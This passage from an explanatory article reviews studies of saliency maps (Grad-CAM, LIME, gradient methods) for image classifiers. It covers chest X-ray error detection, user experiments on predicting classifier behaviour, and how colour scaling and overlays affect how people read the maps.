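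Because a weak signal could still be useful in combination with confidence, the researchers built an error detector from the network's confidence and the stability of its output when they mirrored the X-ray, then added Grad-CAM's enrichment. The results rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 for either network at any site. For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, the detector's score fell from 0.669 to 0.646. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often, other things being equal, so the detector treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi the relationship was reversed. Refitting the detector with local labels corrected the direction, but the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

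In Hanoi, 57% of DenseNet-121's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered this to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50%. At the NIH, selecting flags by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping them all.

### Wrong flags also have evidence in the chest

According to Chapagai and colleagues, a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence for a disease, and this evidence is usually in the chest, as it is for a correct flag. DenseNet-121's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags, and fewer than 3% of the flags had enrichment below 1.

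Enrichment is a crude summary, though. A map that marks the wrong lung can have the same enrichment as one that marks the correct lung, but a radiologist would see the difference. The study had no human readers, so it doesn't show that radiologists would do as badly as the formula.

Other results from the study suggest that doctors would have difficulty using the maps to decide which of the classifier's flags to reject. On a set of findings from Stanford that radiologists had also located, the brightest point of DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM map fell inside the finding 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for a point chosen by a radiologist. Among all the annotated Stanford findings that the network had correctly flagged, the map's brightest point fell inside the finding 68.7% of the time. A doctor who rejected every flag whose brightest point missed the finding would therefore reject nearly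 a third of these correct flags. The doctor would also need to know where the finding was, and would then have little need for the classifier.

DenseNet-121's worst failure at Stanford was in detecting oedema (fluid in the lungs), and a map couldn't have fixed it. The model detected 42% of oedema cases at the NIH but fewer than 1% at Stanford. It still ranked patients with oedema above most patients without it, but the threshold chosen at the NIH was far too high for Stanford. Choosing a new threshold on local X-rays is a more direct remedy than studying heatmaps.

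Which method disagreed with the others also depended on the network. It was LIME on DenseNet-121 but Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, where LIME and Expected Gradients agreed fairly well (correlations of 0.51 to 0.62) and Grad-CAM correlated with them at only 0.08 to 0.22. The researchers suggest that disagreement between methods might reveal errors better than enrichment does, but they didn't test this.

### Guessing a classifier's accuracy from its maps

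People might also use maps to form a general impression of a classifier. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an online experiment with 168 graduates in information and communication technology (the results tables list 166). Each participant saw maps from only one of three methods: Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients during the backward pass and produces maps that look like fine line drawings. The study didn't include Expected Gradients.

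In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs of one ImageNet class with the maps for a ResNet-50. They estimated what percentage of photographs in that class the network classified correctly, then predicted which of six more photographs it would get right.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the accuracy estimates (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
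| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best score on automatic metrics (of seven) | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Participants with Grad-CAM maps gave significantly better estimates than the other two groups. For single photographs, they significantly outperformed only the LIME group.

These differences are small, and all three groups did badly. A ResNet-50 typically classifies about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the test photographs were a representative sample, a participant who ignored the maps and always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time. The experiment had no group without maps, so we can't tell whether Grad-CAM helped people or just misled them less than the other methods did.

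Participants didn't notice these difficulties. After the instructions and two practice rounds, 96% agreed that they understood how to evaluate a classifier with saliency maps. The groups didn't differ significantly in trust or in satisfaction with the maps, so asking users which maps they liked would not have shown which maps helped them more.

The automatic metrics were also a poor guide to how well users did. Guided Backpropagation scored best on most of them, but users made better estimates with Grad-CAM. Kares and colleagues then checked, within each group, whether maps with better scores went with better estimates. For two metrics they did, in two groups each: better deletion scores went with smaller errors for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, as did a higher share of attribution inside the object's box for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. But steadier maps went with larger errors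 for Grad-CAM and LIME, as did better insertion scores for LIME.

The individual associations are weak evidence. Each group saw the same 12 classes, so each metric had only 12 different values per method, and the analysis didn't account for the possibility that some classes are easier to judge than others. For example, a network's accuracy on ostriches may be easy to guess for reasons unrelated to the maps.

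### Coarse maps for snow, fine maps for leaves

A larger set of experiments did include people who saw no maps. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new pictures without maps. One control group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture without using the classifier.

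The classifier in the first task separated wolves from huskies by the image background, like the one in the original LIME paper. The second task used similarly shaped leaves from two plant families, which the classifier seemed to tell apart by their veins or edges. In the third, a ResNet-50 confused red foxes with kit foxes. For the wolves and foxes, half of the answers shown were wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help.

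The table shows how often participants predicted the classifier's answer correctly, averaged over the three rounds, for five of the six methods. Bold marks a significant improvement over having no map.

| Map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | **82.5%** | 82.6% | 53.7% |
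| Occlusion | **74.9%** | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | **74.0%** | **85.0%** | 55.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | **83.4%** | 58.7% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | **84.8%** | 60.0% |

Grad-CAM was by far the best method for revealing the reliance on background, while the plain gradient barely helped. On the leaves, the plain gradient was among the best methods, and Grad-CAM's improvement was not statistically significant.

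Colin and colleagues suggest that this reversal comes from the size of the evidence. Snow fills a large area, and Grad-CAM's coarse grid shows it as one patch. The plain gradient breaks it into many dots, so it is hard to tell whether the classifier used the snow as a whole or some complicated combination of details. A leaf vein is much narrower than a Grad-CAM cell, so the cell also covers the tissue around the vein. The dots of a gradient map are an advantage for evidence this fine.

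This explanation is plausible and fits how the maps arise, but the leaf result supports it less strongly than the wolf result does. On the leaves, Grad-CAM was only about two percentage points behind the plain gradient, and both groups got 82.4% in the last round. On the wolves, Grad-CAM was 17 points ahead. In these experiments, coarse maps helped a lot when the relevant features were large and did little harm when they were small. Grad-CAM users seemed to need more time to find the leaf features, but they still did better than people without maps.

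Coarseness may matter more when the user has to find an exact place. In the chest X-ray study, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the finding for 96% of enlarged hearts at the NIH but only 5% of thickened lung linings in Hanoi. A heart covers several of DenseNet-121's grid cells, each 32 pixels wide, while a thickened lining can be a narrow strip along the edge of the lung. Coarseness is probably only part of the reason for the gap, because the hospitals differ and the network may not have used the lining at all.

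None of the methods helped with the foxes. A fine map and a coarse one may both mark the ears correctly, but neither shows whether the network responded to their length, colour or shape. Colin and colleagues found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. They also found that methods with better deletion scores were no more useful to people and, if anything, were less useful.

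*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes these experiments, concludes that saliency maps can reveal biases in simple settings but fail in complex ones. The fox results support this, but the leaf results are a partial exception, because people with no training in botany became 7 to 10 points better at predicting the decisions of a classifier that relied on details they would not have thought of.

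Colin and colleagues did not test LIME or Expected Gradients. LIME might work well for the snow, since its segments are also large patches, and the original LIME paper reports that its maps helped people notice that a similar classifier relied on snow. On the leaves, LIME could easily merge a vein into a larger segment. Integrated Gradients, the closest relative of Expected Gradients that they tested, was useful for the leaves but not clearly useful for the wolves. Expected Gradients may behave similarly, though its different reference images could change the maps considerably.

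### How colour scales change what people see

People see colours rather than attributions, and somebody has to decide which attribution gets which colour. A common way is to choose a lower cut-off $p_0$ and an upper cut-off $p_1$. Every attribution $s$ between them gets a position on the colour scale:

$$\text{position}=\frac{s-p_0}{p_1-p_0}$$

Everything below $p_0$ gets the darkest colour, and everything above $p_1$ gets the brightest. Suppose a map assigns 0.9 to a dog and 0.3 to the grass around it:

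| Cut-offs | Dog | Grass | What a viewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | a bright dog on dim grass |
| 0.3 and 0.9 | 1 | 0 | only the dog |
| 0 and 0.3 | 1 | 1 | dog and grass equally bright |

The attributions are the same in all three rows, but the last version makes weak attribution on the grass look as strong as the attribution on the dog.

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) tested choices of cut-off and display style on 90 people. The study used Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-50, mostly ambiguous ones that covered too much, too little or only part of the object. Participants saw nine versions of each map with different cut-offs and selected all those that matched the object well. One group saw heatmaps, another contour lines and a third binary masks. The study didn't test LIME or Expected Gradients.

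Participants tolerated maps that spilled over the object's edges more than maps that missed parts of it. They accepted an average of 3.6 of the nine versions when the map covered too much and 2.4 when it covered too little. For maps that covered too much, they accepted 3.9 heatmaps but only 2.6 masks, apparently because they ignored the heatmaps' dimmer areas, which masks don't have.

This tolerance favours Grad-CAM, whose large cells often spill over an object's edges. It also means people may overlook false highlights around an object if those highlights are dimmer than the ones on it. But the task was to judge whether the map matched the object, so a map that correctly marks the snow behind a husky would fail.

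People also preferred a higher minimum cut-off when a map covered too much, because it removes the excess, and a lower one when the map covered too little. A designer who adjusts the cut-off for each picture can therefore make quite different maps look well aligned. Zhao and colleagues built a prototype that predicts which settings people will accept. They intended it to help designers communicate, but someone could use the same predictions to make a bad map look convincing.

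Automatic rescaling can have the same effect. It is most misleading for nearly flat maps, such as many of ViT-B/16's Grad-CAM maps in the chest X-ray study, because it stretches even values that run only from 1.00 to 1.05 across the whole colour scale.

Researchers often cut off the highest values before rescaling so that a single extreme pixel doesn't set the scale. In their figures, Chapagai and colleagues give the brightest 0.5% of pixels the same top colour, which is 512 pixels in an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels. The cut-off makes the pattern easier to see, but it hides differences among these pixels, even if one has ten times the attribution of another.

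### Maps laid over the photograph

An overlay mixes the map's colours with those of the picture. At 50% opacity, a pixel's displayed brightness is the average of its brightness in the map and in the picture. If the map runs from black for no attribution to white for the maximum, a weak attribution of 0.2 on white snow is displayed as (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. The maximum attribution on black fur is displayed as (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, so the snow looks brighter although the fur has five times its attribution. A coloured scale makes the map easier to separate from the picture, but the picture's brightness still shows through.

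An overlay can also make a coarse map look more precise than it is, because the photograph's sharp outline shows through the blurred highlight, and a viewer may assume that the highlight follows it. Without the photograph, though, it can be hard to tell which object the highlight belongs to.

How a map is displayed can affect comparisons between methods. In their experiment, Kares and colleagues laid Grad-CAM's maps over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's over a faint one and Guided Backpropagation's over none. These are the usual ways of presenting the three methods, and all participants could see the original photograph above the map. Still, the Grad-CAM group didn't have to match the map to the photograph in their heads, which may account for some of Grad-CAM's small advantage. The perception study by Zhao and colleagues placed the photograph beside the map, so it doesn't measure the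 effect of an overlay.

A fair test of the three methods on people would show every map both beside and over the same photograph, with the same opacity. A colour bar showing the actual attribution values would help viewers recognise a nearly flat map. The test would also need a group that sees no maps and a group that sees Expected Gradients maps, since none of these user studies included that method.
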